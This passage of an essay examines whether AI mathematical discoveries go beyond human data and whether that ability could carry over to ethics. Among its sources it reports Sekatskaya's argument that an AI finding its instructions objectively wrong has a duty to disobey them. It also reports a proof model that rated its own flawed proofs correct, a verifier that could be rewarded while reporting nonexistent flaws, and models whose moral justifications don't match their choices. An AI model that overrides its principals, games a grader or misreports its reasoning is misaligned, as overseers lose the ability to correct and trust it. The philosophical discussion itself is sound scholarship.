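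Overlap here is one minus the distance that Porto's system AViD computes, so two proofs with identical citations score 1. It averaged about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between Opus and Heath. Around 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Heath. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

They also sorted the proofs by how far they departed from Heath's:

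| Model | Same citations | Same path, different level of detail | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, average of three runs | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 63% | 35% |

Proofs took different paths more often for harder propositions. In the Opus runs, the share that did so rose from 10% for the propositions with Heath's shortest proofs to 69% for those with his longest.

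Euclid's proofs are almost certainly in the training data of all three models, so the study is good evidence that the models do not simply reproduce that data. It is much weaker evidence of discovery, because people have been reproving Euclid for over two thousand years, and a proof that differs from Heath's may well be in another textbook. The higher figure also compares a model with itself, and Heath's is the only human text in the study. Two mathematicians given the same instructions might have differed from Heath just as much.

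The study suggests caution about first impressions of novelty. About half of the extra AI citations were to results that Heath's proof uses indirectly, through a later theorem. When a model uses the ingredients of a standard theorem without naming the theorem, an expert may not recognise it. If models do the same in research, some proofs that look unfamiliar may contain more known ideas than they seem to.

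### Attempts at a framework

Liu describes a small case in which an AI agent did contribute to a framework. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch had related bounds for two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and the other about billiards with point particles. They were using Pharos, which Liu's group had helped to develop and which was built on GPT-6 Astra. Bosch suggested that the problems might have a common framework. In an hour or less, Pharos wrote a manuscript that put both under a single definition, using the language of Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard formulation of the laws of motion. Pharos came up with the definition, and a person came up with the name "collision systems".

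The framework was also useful. Pharos lowered the upper bound on the base of an exponential from 8 to 3.98 and, for a relaxed version of the problem, raised the lower bound from $2^{1/3}$, about 1.26, to $3^{1/4}$, about 1.32. This is evidence against the claim that AI cannot produce a useful new definition. But humans suggested looking for a framework, the language it used was nearly two centuries old, and a definition covering two problems is much less than a theory that reorganises a subject.

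In another of Liu's cases, an earlier agent called Rethlas contributed less. The case concerns polynomials attached to matroids, which are abstract versions of linear independence. One conjecture was that all the roots of these polynomials are real, and another was that their coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its neighbours. Rethlas disproved the first conjecture with an explicit example in just under five hours. Human mathematicians then turned the example into a general method, explained it geometrically and found a polynomial whose coefficients have more than one peak. Either conjecture would rule this out, so the polynomial disproved both.

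Liu takes the case as a sign that understanding still needs human experts. But Rethlas had received only the first conjecture, with the instruction to prove or disprove it, so its task did not call for a general method.

A related test is whether AI can pose questions that open up new work. In 2023, Yang-Hui He and colleagues half-jokingly proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, a conjecture must come from AI without human steering, be precise, and be interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. He writes that no major conjecture has passed. The closest is murmurations, a wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves that he and three colleagues found with machine learning. Number theorists are still working on it, but people steered the discovery.

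### Proofs that few people understand

Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge had a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he judged unreadable and did not post, and Pagel notes that no human has read the original Lean code. She thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where they are.

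Specialists cannot yet say with much confidence whether the Unique Games code is entirely new, or whether chains of theta lifts will be useful for anything besides the Riemann hypothesis and its relatives. Aaronson expects the ideas of the Riemann proof to take years to distil, according to Torres. That work has at least begun, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

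Theories often emerge when people rewrite a difficult proof and work out which parts apply elsewhere. Lee, Pohoata and Zhu did something like this when they turned the unit distance disproof into a general method. If mathematicians build a theory from the chains of theta lifts, dividing the credit between them and Claude may be as hard as it already is for the proof.

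## Whether a theorem already contained in human axioms can be new knowledge

Even if the chains of theta lifts develop into a theory, all its theorems will follow from axioms people chose long before Claude existed. Some philosophers have argued that a theorem adds nothing to the axioms behind it. If they are right, no proof can take a machine beyond human data, even one that surprises experts.

### The containment objection

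The argument has three premises:

1. A proof shows that its conclusion follows from its axioms.
2. Whatever follows from the axioms is already contained in them.
3. The axioms are part of the human data.

It concludes that no theorem a machine proves goes beyond the human data.

The difficulty with this argument is what "contained" means. Its account of proof and its claim about the data leave little to dispute. People wrote Lean's logical rules and its three axioms, and many textbooks print the usual axioms of set theory.

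*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a 1945 passage in which the philosopher Carl Hempel defended the view that theorems are already contained in their axioms. Hempel wrote that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with the postulates of geometry, and that it can be new only psychologically, to someone who had not noticed that the postulates imply it.

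A standard way of measuring information agrees with Hempel's view. It identifies the information in a statement with the possible situations that the statement rules out. Suppose A and B can each be true or false, which makes four situations. "A or B" rules out the one in which both are false, and "not A" rules out the two in which A is true. This leaves only the situation in which A is false and B is true. The premises have already excluded both situations that B rules out, so given the premises, B has probability 1 and carries zero bits. The same calculation gives zero for every valid deduction, including any proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

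D'Agostino (2017) quotes a paradox from Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. An inference is invalid if its conclusion is not contained in the premises and useless if it is, so inferences "cannot be both valid and useful". In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problems of induction were a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka thought mathematics obviously gives people new information in some sense, and he wanted to know what that sense was.

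### Surface and depth information

Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, points out that some possibilities a statement seems to leave open are only apparent, and that discarding them requires deduction. Surface information is a measure that still counts these apparent possibilities, while depth information excludes them. Deduction can increase surface information but never depth information.

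Before November 2026, for example, a zero of the zeta function off the critical line looked possible. The axioms had already ruled it out, so the proof added no depth information, but it removed a possibility that nobody had been able to exclude. Whether Gowers's hints are surprising also depends on the reasoner, because one who knew every consequence of the axioms would find none of them surprising.

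Hintikka linked the growth of surface information to steps that introduce new objects into an argument. The midpoint that AlphaGeometry adds to an isosceles triangle seems to be such a step. But D'Agostino and Floridi object that this covers only some deductions. In propositional logic, which studies how "and", "or", "not" and "if" connect whole statements, Hintikka's two measures are always equal, so every deduction counts as uninformative.

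Hintikka's reason was that a mechanical procedure can settle any question in propositional logic. The procedure lists every way of assigning true or false to the basic statements and checks whether the conclusion holds wherever the premises do. With 100 basic statements, the list has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods handle many problems quickly, but nobody knows one that is fast for all, and most specialists believe that none exists. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore find it odd to call the conclusion's information "contained" in the premises when no feasible procedure can extract it.

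Their own measure depends on what they call virtual information, which is anything a reasoner must assume temporarily although the premises do not supply it. A familiar proof shows how this works. To show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, let $c=\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$. If $c$ is rational, it is the example. If $c$ is irrational, then

$$c^{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,2}=2$$

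is the example. The proof works without establishing which case is true, but it has to assume each in turn.

D'Agostino and Floridi begin with a weak logic that forbids such assumptions and has a fast decision procedure. They then allow assumptions within assumptions, one level at a time. Each level has a feasible procedure, but higher levels take more computation, so a deduction that needs a higher level is more informative. This is a better answer to Hempel than Hintikka's because it ties novelty to the work a deduction requires. But it covers only propositional logic, so it cannot be used to score a proof about prime numbers.

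### Dummett on validity and usefulness

The philosopher Michael Dummett asked how deduction can be both legitimate and useful. *The Justification of Deduction* (Pinto, 2001) quotes him as saying that an inference is legitimate only if recognising the premises as true already does whatever recognising the conclusion requires, but useful only if someone can recognise the premises without yet having recognised the conclusion. Dummett saw no outright contradiction, because a person can have the means to recognise something and never use them.

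One of his examples is the old city of Königsberg, which had seven bridges. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody can walk across all of them without crossing at least one twice. The bridges joined four areas of land, one with five bridges and the others with three each. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave. If the walk crosses every bridge exactly once, an area with an odd number of bridges must be the start or the end. At most two areas can be the start or the end, but all four have an odd number of bridges.

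Before Euler, people could have checked whether a walk can cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once by trying the bridges in all $7! = 5{,}040$ orders. With 20 bridges there would be about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, but Euler's method would still require only counting the bridges at each land area.

Onishi (2012), in *Usefulness of Deduction and Proof-theoretic semantics*, explains how Dummett resolved the tension between the validity of deduction and its usefulness. In the Königsberg bridge problem, watching a walker cross a bridge twice verifies the conclusion directly, while Euler's argument verifies it indirectly. The argument is valid because anyone with a sufficiently detailed record of the walk could find the repeated bridge, and it is useful because it applies even if nobody kept a record. Onishi adds that direct verification is sometimes possible only in principle, or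 no longer possible at all. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case because it covers infinitely many zeros, so calculating them one by one could never establish it.

### How far a theorem can be from its axioms

One reply to Hempel is that many trivial steps add up to a nontrivial result. Pinto expects that Dummett would reject this reply. If no single step adds to what a person knows, it is unclear how a chain of such steps could.

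Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a prover has 20 possible moves at each step and needs 40 steps to reach a theorem. The number of possible sequences is

$$20^{40}\approx 1.1\times10^{52}.$$

Checking a correct 40-step proof takes only 40 steps, but finding one by brute force is infeasible. If each step has 20 options, a billion computers, each testing a billion sequences a second, would need about $3.5\times10^{26}$ years to try every sequence. Even if a million sequences proved the theorem, a random one would have only about a 1 in $10^{46}$ chance of being among them.

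Each step is trivial to check, but someone still has to choose it. Picking one move out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits of information, so specifying the whole proof takes about 173 bits. The distance that puzzled Pinto lies in these choices, since the axioms allow the moves but don't specify which one to take at each step.

Prior knowledge greatly shortens the search for a proof. If experience narrows the 20 moves at each step of a 40-step proof to two plausible ones, about 1.1 trillion sequences remain, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them in 18 minutes. If a colleague instead names three lemmas that divide the proof into four parts of ten steps, the same computer could search all four parts in about 11 hours, even trying all 20 moves at each step. Human mathematics supplies both kinds of help, so the discovery of a theorem missing from human data may still depend heavily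 on human mathematics.

In a 1956 letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length $n$. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to $n$ or $n^2$, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". He thought this entirely possible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson explains that Gödel's question is essentially what is now called P versus NP, which is still open, and that nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that finding proofs is harder in general than checking them.

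### Information created by computation

A program a few pages long could list every possible Lean file in order of length and keep those that prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it would eventually find a proof. By ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, the output therefore contains hardly more information than the program. But if the 76,000-line proof has 40 characters per line, drawn from 100 possible characters, the program might have to go through about $10^{6{,}000{,}000}$ files first.

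Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this way of measuring information goes wrong because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. As examples of gaining knowledge without new external data, they cite mathematicians reasoning from axioms and AlphaZero, which learned strategy from little more than the rules of its games.

They also prove a version of this point for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from random. If a generator turns $k$ bits into $n$, the string contains almost $n-k$ more bits of information than the seed for an observer with limited time. For a 256-bit seed and a million-bit string, that is nearly a million extra bits, although an observer with unlimited time would find only 256 bits in the string. The theorem depends on such generators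 existing, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

Finzi and colleagues measure the learnable structure in data, which they call epiplexity, separately from its random-looking content, because nobody can learn anything from a million random-looking bits. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. The models quickly mastered one rule, which produced repetitive patterns, and learned almost nothing from another, whose results looked random. They learned a third rule's patterns slowly and only partly, but extracted much more structure from them. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of a set of rules is a poor guide to how much someone can learn from their consequences. Mathematics has a similar contrast between the product of two random 50-digit numbers and a theorem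 that specialists can use, although cell patterns are very different from theorems.

### Implied, stated and findable

A theorem can be related to human data in three ways, which the objection does not distinguish. The data implies a theorem if the theorem follows from axioms in the data. It states the theorem if some document in it presents the theorem as established, in any wording. The theorem is findable from the data, for a given solver and a given amount of time and computing, if that solver could probably prove it within those limits.

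| Result | Implied by human axioms or rules | Stated in human writing | Effort to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Erdős problem 397 | Yes | Yes, by 2012 | A few lines of algebra |
| Product of two random 50-digit numbers | Yes | Almost certainly not | Immediate for a computer |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Yes | Not before May 2026 | Open for 80 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Only as a conjecture before November 2026 | Open for 167 years |
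| Outcome of perfect play in chess | Yes | No | Roughly $10^{60}$ steps, by Aaronson's estimate |

The second premise is true only if "contained" means "implied". The argument then switches without justification to the meaning "stated" or "easily found", which the conclusion needs in order to count against a machine. Turing (1950) identified the underlying mistake as assuming that a mind given a fact immediately has all of its consequences too.

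Like the claim that all mathematics is recombination, the objection would rule out human discoveries as well as AI ones. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms in older books, so by this standard he discovered nothing.

A defender of Hempel could argue, with some merit, that difficulty belongs to the solver and not to the theorem. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats the ideal reasoner as a limit that real reasoners approach as their computing power grows, and a theorem that is out of reach today may be routine for next year's model. P versus NP can't show that a single theorem is hard, because it concerns how effort grows across infinite families of problems, and a solver that happens to know the proof of any one theorem doesn't have to search for it. The best evidence that a particular theorem was hard to find is therefore how long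 capable people searched for it and failed.

The difficulty of finding a result can be computational as well as psychological. In 2011, the largest known prime was $2^{43112609}-1$. Aaronson discusses the next prime after it. That description specifies exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it. Yet nobody would call it a known prime, because no known method, by hand or by machine, computes it nearly as fast as $2^{43112609}-1$ can be computed. Only about one in 30 million numbers of that size is prime. If someone computed it, most people would say they had learned something, even though the axioms of arithmetic already implied the answer.

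Whether mathematical objects exist independently of people makes no difference here, since both sides can agree on which theorems the axioms imply.

### What incompleteness adds

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can recognise, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. He also proved that no such system can prove its own consistency. The containment objection is correct in one narrow sense. A machine whose results must pass a fixed checker can establish only what that checker's axioms imply, so there are truths of arithmetic it can never prove, however much it is trained.

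The same limit applies to people who submit their proofs to Lean. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can do something machines cannot, because a mathematician can see that a formal system is consistent even when the system cannot prove it. Aaronson replies that nobody has shown that people have this reliable insight. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, wrongly believed that his own system was consistent. The theorem also does not apply to a computer that may make occasional mistakes, as people may. Turing had already observed that a person may outwit any given machine, but never all machines at once.

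A language model is one example of a machine without that restriction. It can write down any statement, including a new axiom, and only the checker restricts what counts as proved. Even a short program could add the statement that a system is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and continue indefinitely. It is harder to give people a good reason to accept a new axiom.

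The continuum hypothesis shows why a checker cannot supply that reason. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it. Someone could add either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom, and a proof assistant would check the consequences equally well. Set theorists who want to choose between them have to argue about which axioms are more natural or fruitful.

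No AI result announced by early December 2026 appears to have required a new axiom. The five solutions from FrontierMath Erdős used only Lean's three standard axioms, because the benchmark forbids any others. For OpenAI's ten results from August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists the axioms behind each of twelve main theorems, so readers can check for additions. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof, which it could hardly have done if the code had assumed an extra axiom. This is weak evidence about what the models could do, since nearly all of these tasks asked for proofs from accepted axioms and treated adding a new one as cheating.

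New definitions, such as the code in the Unique Games proof, add no axioms. A definition in Lean abbreviates something the system could already express, so any older statement that can be proved with it can also be proved without it. But the proof may be far longer without it. If each of 40 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes more than a trillion copies of the starting expression. Pinto credits Frege with the related insight that following a proof can require forming new concepts. A machine that finds the right definition can therefore make a theorem practical to prove for the first time, even though the axioms already implied it.

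The objection does identify a real limit of the results so far, since they still depend on axioms that people chose and had reasons to trust. If those axioms turned out to be inconsistent, the fact that Lean accepted a proof would be no evidence that the theorem is true. A machine would go beyond these axioms if it proposed a new one that settled a question like the continuum hypothesis and gave set theorists reasons to adopt it.

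## What each kind of result supports about abstract truths beyond human data

Set theorists would have to judge a new axiom by argument, and moral philosophers have to approach almost all their questions that way. Some people still expect AI's success in mathematics to carry over to ethics, and hope that machines will find moral truths that people have missed.

### The argument in four steps

That hope rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

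1. AI has reached mathematical truths that are absent from human data.
2. Something other than human opinion certified them.
3. The ability that found them extends beyond fields with a checker.
4. So AI could reach other abstract truths, including moral ones, that humans have not recognised.

Step 1 requires only that nobody had stated these truths, so the objection that axioms already contain every theorem does not undermine it. Step 4 also requires that there be moral truths to find, and it concerns only what AI could reach. An AI might reach a moral truth without anyone being able to tell, and then the discovery would be of little use.

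In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial should all accept the same theorem if the proof is correct. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She isn't certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are open questions. She also concludes that an AI that found its instructions to be objectively wrong would have a duty to disobey them. People would then badly need a way to tell a moral discovery from a mistake.

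In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Shang Lu (2026) draws an analogy with board games. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its success to brute-force search and rules written by people. AlphaGo and its successors found strategies that professional Go players began to study and adopt, and many people now credit them with insight into the game. Lu thinks an AI could similarly be described as having its own ethics if it developed principles that nobody had supplied and people learned from them. The analogy is about how to describe such a system, and Lu does not claim it would be right about morality. Professionals copied AlphaGo's moves because those moves win games, but ethics has no comparable measure of success.

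### Which results support which step

| Kind of result | Step 1: absent from human data | Step 2: certified without human opinion | Step 3: extends beyond fields with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | No. Someone had already written the answer down. | Sometimes, since Lean can check an old answer too. | Very little. An AI could also find forgotten moral arguments, but only ones that people had made. |
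| Scored search | Yes. Nobody had published a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions. | Yes. A short program tests the object and measures its size. | None. The search cannot run without a scorer. |
| Machine-made training | Partly. The systems learned mostly from proofs no person wrote, but people already knew the olympiad answers. | Yes. A deduction engine or Lean produced or accepted those proofs. | None. The systems learned from what the engine or checker supplied. |
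| Unpublished problems | Partly. The model had no solution to copy, but the contributors had one. | Often not. Human referees graded First Proof. | Some. Models worked in ordinary language, though still on mathematics. |
| Recombination | Yes. Nobody knew of a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. | Often. Lean accepted the solution to Erdős problem 12. | Some. Connecting distant ideas is useful in any field, but here the model could calculate whether a connection worked. |
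| New construction | Yes, if the code in the Unique Games proof is as new as it looks. | Yes. The proof came with a Lean certificate. | Very little. People relied on Lean because they did not yet understand the proof. |

Steps 1 and 2 are well supported, but the results that support them best help least with step 3. Referees can assess a new proof that follows a familiar approach, but they depend on a proof checker when the central object is unfamiliar or the proof runs to 17 million lines. Without Lean, many mathematicians would probably have dismissed the Riemann proof as another failed attempt. There would be no comparable way to check a radically new moral argument.

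### Olympiad proofs without a formal checker

The best evidence for step 3 comes from the models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad while writing proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, wrote that such proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards" (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). His colleague Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and that OpenAI's new general-purpose agent used the same reinforcement learning system (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). The model also left blank the question it could not solve, which Wei took as an early sign that it could recognise its own limits.

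A program cannot mark a five-page proof by comparing one number with an answer key, so rewarding a model for such proofs is progress beyond the simplest kind of reward. But Wei said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can more easily agree on whether a proof is correct. He expected more disagreement about poetry.

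Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu described the training only in general terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts first gave sample proofs a score $s$ of 1, 0.5 or 0. The team trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those scores, with a reward based on

$$1-|s'-s|,$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's own score. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof the experts had marked 0 therefore earned half of this reward.

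Under this formula, the verifier could earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it reported did not exist. To prevent this, experts graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a third model to do the same. The team then trained a proof-writing model to earn high scores from the verifier. In the last two rounds, the models labelled new proofs without human marking. The finished system solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

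DeepSeek's recipe replaces Lean with a verifier that learned its standards from experts, so it still relies indirectly on human judgment. This works in mathematics because experts largely agree on what counts as a gap and can point to the line where it occurs. The team could also compare the automatic labels with expert judgments, and found that they matched well. The result supports a weaker version of step 3, in which AI can do without a formal checker where people reliably recognise mistakes.

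The experiment also gives a reason to worry about fields without a good verifier. When the proof writer had to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors.

Most reasoning models also train on problems whose answers a program can check, and this training may have contributed a lot to the skills they later show in ordinary prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields that allow this kind of training, but it doesn't list ethics.

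### How much of the skill carries over

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured some of this transfer in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, with a reward for each correct answer, and another on open-ended chat, where a reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies.

| Training | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) |
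|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, scored for correctness | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, scored by the reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Practising mathematics gave the model about 45% of the improvement that chat training gave on the first chat test, and 71% on the second, so the skill partly carries over. But the chat scores measure how often another language model preferred the answer, and both models and people can prefer a false answer. Some of the gain may also come from learning to give complete answers, since the starting model had no training in conversation.

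*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote about 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about the dilemmas should include. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*, which is direct evidence against a general reasoning ability that improves everything at once.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this test underrates the models. They asked the models to write their own criteria, as the philosophers had done, and three leading models covered 83% to 89% of the human considerations. The models also listed many that the philosophers had left out. When Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite criteria that were too specific, the average score on the original test rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

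Zhu and Lazar's reply is persuasive about what models know, but less so about what they could discover. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86% of the same considerations, so the task seems to need little more than familiarity with how people discuss moral problems. In one sample, about 45% of the points raised only by the models concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers may not count all of these as moral considerations. They add that no formal method yet validates the logic of an answer to a moral problem, and that someone must still decide whether its moral approach is reasonable.

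Fluent moral language can also mislead. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares 13 models and finds that nearly all, regardless of size, use the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning, but some give justifications that don't match their choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism".

Explaining proofs offers a useful comparison within mathematics, because no program can check how good an explanation is. Tao observes that AI-written mathematics tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past, or even obscure, the most original steps. He expects it to improve, but calls exposition a much fuzzier target than correctness. The same systems are therefore strong at proving theorems, which a program can check, but much weaker at explaining them. Companies may have put less effort into exposition, but that would also be true of moral philosophy.

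### A false lemma and a new moral claim

Suppose a model needs a lemma that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards. The formula gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, and continues to give primes for the first forty values. A referee who tried a dozen cases would find nothing wrong. But no proof that the model submits will get past Lean, and at $n=40$

$$40^2+40+41 = 1681 = 41^2.$$

Lean can confirm this in an instant. The model has to repair the lemma or drop it, however many experts believed it.

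Now suppose the model proposes that pain matters less if the person will forget it completely, and gives a careful ten-page argument that six out of ten philosophers find convincing. Someone then describes a surgeon who withholds anaesthetic and afterwards gives the patient a drug that erases the memory. The principle implies that this is less wrong than most people think. Many philosophers would reject the principle for that reason, but a defender can reply that the reaction to the surgeon is the mistake, so the case does not settle the matter the way $41^2$ does.

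Nor can anyone measure how often the judges are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 new moral claims are true, and the judges accept 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. They will accept 6 true claims and 27 false ones, so only 18% of the accepted claims are true. In mathematics, one could measure these error rates by checking the judges' verdicts in Lean, but in ethics one would first have to know which claims are true.

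Human judges are least reliable on the claims that step 4 is about. Most judges would at first mark down a moral truth that humans have not recognised, so a model that learned from their ratings would learn to avoid it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes the general point that learned rewards are "bounded by the raters that produce them". Argument can change judges' minds, as opponents of slavery changed many. But a skilled writer can also argue for a false claim, and a model that practises persuading people may get better at arguing for both true and false claims.

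### Possible substitutes for a checker

Part of moral philosophy does have a checker. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a forum post, suggests that AI could contribute proofs that start from plausible moral axioms. A version of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what such a proof can do. Consider four claims:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.
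- Of two populations of the same size, one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better.
- If B is at least as good as A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.
- A million people with welfare 100 are better than 100 million people with welfare 2.

By the first claim, adding 99 million people with welfare 1 to the million happy people makes things no worse. The total welfare is then 199 million. A population of 100 million people with welfare 2 has a total of 200 million, so by the second claim it is better than the enlarged population. By the third claim, it is also better than the original million, which contradicts the fourth.

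Lean could certify that the four claims conflict. An AI might well find conflicts of this kind that nobody has noticed, and these conflicts would be new truths about ethics. But Lean could not show which claim to give up.

Coherence, the first substitute for a checker, has the same limitation. Dropping any one of the four claims removes the contradiction, so there are at least four ways to be consistent. Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, offers a way to choose among them. One adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, and might give up the first claim because the result in the fourth is harder to deny. The outcome depends on the starting principles and judgments, so an AI that begins with human intuitions may only make human errors more consistent.

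Even mathematicians can't fully rely on this method when they choose axioms. Bertrand Russell and Kurt Gödel suggested that intuitions support axioms much as observations support scientific laws. Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, reply that the decisive difference is that scientists agree on the data their laws must explain. Moral intuitions vary at least as much as intuitions about sets, so they are hardly a firmer starting point.

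Another substitute is to have experts judge the quality of the argument. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) turns the *MoReBench* criteria into rewards, which gives moral reasoning something like a scorer. *MoReBench*'s developers had already checked how those criteria treat opposite conclusions. Experts wrote strong arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas, and the average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The developers wanted this result, since they think a dilemma can have several defensible answers. But training on such scores teaches a model to argue well for either side and doesn't help it choose the right one.

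The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a way to extend expert judgment. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could grade a first generation of AIs, which would grade the next, and so on. DeepSeek did something similar when its models took over the grading of proofs. Its engineers could still ask experts whether the grades were right, but philosophers might be unable to follow the later generations' work. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

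The researcher Carl Shulman's plan is the most direct attempt to establish step 3, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to simplicity or intuition. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to those that did best.

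Testing AIs on their forecasts would rule out some bad habits of reasoning, but it might not rule out enough. Suppose two AIs forecast equally well, but one trusts general moral principles and the other trusts reactions to particular cases. Their forecasts give no reason to prefer either, and they may disagree about most of ethics. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests looking for agreement among the AIs, but this would help only if they had not all learned from the same human writing.

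Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay defends this personal estimate with a good argument. Evolution did not select humans for philosophical knowledge, yet people seem to have some. They know, for example, that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, although no experiment could establish this. If humans acquired such knowledge without anything to check their answers, machines may be able to as well.

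### Is philosophy different from other subjects?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science much like the others and advances through the small contributions of many researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, another forum post, argues that if he is right, AI systems that can automate mathematics and physics should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once.

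The post's author nevertheless leans towards the opposing view of Wei Dai, who has written about the problem for years. Wei Dai argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. A commenter on the post adds that it is easy to get stuck on a wrong answer in philosophy, because contradictions are less obvious than in mathematics and hypothetical cases are hard to test.

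The second view fits the evidence better so far. AI has made its most striking discoveries where errors are easiest to expose, and nobody has shown a comparable discovery in philosophy. Part of the reason may be that an original philosophical argument by an AI would be harder to recognize, since there would be no definitive way to check it.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith still sees a practical need to work on the problem, because AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. He wants AIs to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which is a more modest goal than discovering moral truths that hold regardless of what people think.

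### Clarke-Doane on morality and mathematics

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues in *Morality and Mathematics* that mathematics and morality differ less in whether their claims can be proved than they seem to. According to his summary of the book, *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), mathematical beliefs have no better claim than moral ones to be self-evident or provable. The usual objection to comparing the two subjects is that mathematics has proofs and morality does not. Clarke-Doane's earlier *Moral Epistemology* (2014) quotes the philosopher James Rachels making this objection.

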